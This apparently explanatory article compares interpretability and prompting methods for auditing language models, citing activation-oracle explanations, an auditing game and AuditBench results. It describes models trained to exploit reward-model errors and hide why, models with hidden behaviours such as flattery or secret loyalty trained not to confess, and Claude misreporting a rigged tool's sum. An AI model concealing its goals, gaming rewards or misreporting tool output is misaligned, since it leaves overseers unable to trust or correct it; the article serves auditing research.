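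The activations suggested that the model had linked the text to Russian before it reached the word "vodka". Anthropic describes the case in the model's system card, its published safety report, which calls the tool that puts activations into words an "activation oracle". The words "next" and "sitting" both come before "vodka". For "next", the tool's explanation was that "the text opens with Russian", and an SAE feature for Russia also became active there. For "sitting", the tool described broken English that was probably a translation from Russian.

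Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" to test whether the word had triggered the Russian answer, and the model still answered in Russian. They also examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer long before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

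The model seemed preoccupied with the user's "real" native language. This suggested that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. The researchers later found training examples that fit this description.

The explanation alone would have been weak evidence, because such explanations often contain invented details. Changing the word showed only that "vodka" wasn't necessary, and the training data contained a plausible cause. Removing the direction for Russian from the activations could have provided another check, by showing whether the answer returned to English. The published accounts report neither that test nor a new training run without the faulty examples.

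Another case from the same audit shows why an explanation's position in the text matters. A rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and Claude reported that the tool had returned 491. The researchers traced this answer to a calculation Claude had made while reading the question. Features for deception were active, which suggested that Claude meant to mislead, but they became active only after it had given the answer, so Claude had apparently registered the discrepancy without planning it.

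### Auditing agents with and without NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent discover why a model misbehaves. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit errors in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The researchers had first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to act on 47 of them and hide the reason.

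Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the auditor and had different tools in each condition. An audit succeeded if the report established that the target had knowledge of these errors as a documented phenomenon, not just that the recipes contained chocolate.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents without access to the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. When agents could search only the pretraining data, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and NLAs added nothing.

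The advantage is limited. Agents with NLAs and no training data still failed at least 85 percent of the time, and NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it had learned from the same documents. An NLA for a later layer never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who chose that layer would have missed the cause. The researchers had also changed an earlier grading rule to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which may have favoured NLAs.

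This experiment compares ways of reading a model, but Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, included steering among the agent's tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each one and made ten guesses, and any correct guess counted as a success:

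| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Varied prompts: continue a raw text | 58.0% |
| Varied prompts: write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Varied prompts: continue an answer already begun | 51.6% |

A second model wrote the varied prompts. When the agent had to write them itself, these techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

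Steering made the agent worse because models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. A steered model's confession therefore needs checking against the unsteered model's behaviour.

The quality of the vector also matters. Herbster and colleagues repeated the test with their own honesty vector, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The agent found 83 to 91 percent of the hidden behaviours with steering and 42 to 44 percent without it. On the same groups of models, the best prompting tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' test had succeeded 83 to 87 percent of the time. So a good vector seems to match good prompts on these models, but Herbster and colleagues didn't report results for the models trained on example conversations, which are harder to audit.

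### A sample audit record

For the Eiffel Tower example, the record below lists what an outsider would need to repeat a test of each route. The sampling settings and the numbers of trials and comparison runs are invented.

| Field | Steering prompt | Activation edit |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Feature 21576 of a named SAE for layer 15, labelled "references to the Eiffel Tower" | Same |
| Intended change | The tower appears in every answer | Same |
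| Model | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: exact version of the weights, numerical precision and software | Same |
| Intervention | "Mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, whatever the question." | h′ = h + 8v, with a file containing v, the feature's decoder direction at length one |
| Place | System prompt, with the full chat format | Residual stream after layer 15, at every token of the answer and none of the question |
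| Selection | First wording, with no others tried | Best of 14 strengths on 50 questions kept out of the final test |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.5, at most 256 tokens, random seeds 1 to 5 | Same |
| Comparison runs | No system prompt, a neutral prompt of equal length, three paraphrases | Strength 0, strength −8, 100 random directions with equal effect on neutral text |
| Internal check | Value of feature 21576 on the same answer with and without the prompt | Component along v at layer 15 and later layers, on the same answer with and without the edit |
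| Side effects | Relevance, fluency, maths accuracy, refusal of harmful requests | Same |
| Results | All questions and answers, including failures, and the judge's instructions | Same |

Small omissions can make an edit impossible to repeat. Some software numbers layers from 0 and some from 1, so "layer 15" can mean two different layers, and the record should state which numbering it uses. It should also include a checksum of the vector file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the numbers. Luo and colleagues saved these codes before looking at their final results, which makes a later substitution detectable.

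The selection field matters equally for both routes. A prompt that worked on the first attempt is stronger evidence than the best of 50 wordings, and a vector that worked at one preset strength is stronger evidence than one tuned on the test questions.

### Who can run the tests

With a closed model, outside auditors can test how a prompt affects the model's behaviour, including side effects, but they need the developer's help to check its internals or edit its activations. The developer could run the auditors' edits on its own machines and return the model's answers, but the auditors would have to trust that the edits had been applied correctly.

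Some prompt tests also need more than ordinary access. Two of the best tools in AuditBench have the model continue raw text or a partly written answer. Anthropic says the public interface for Claude Opus 4.6 doesn't let users write the start of the model's answer.

Open models allow both kinds of test, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released NLAs for several of them. Training a new NLA takes a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Reading activations with an NLA is also slow because it generates about 500 tokens for each one, so auditors of long transcripts have to choose which parts to examine.

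Few studies directly examine how well auditors understand the two routes. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) reports interviews with experts who were debugging models, first with scores for each component's contribution to a prediction and then with steering controls as well. Steering always came second, so it may not have caused the changes in the experts' reasoning, and the study didn't compare steering with prompting. Nobody appears to have given auditors the same intended change as a prompt and as a labelled edit, then asked them to predict the model's answers to new questions.
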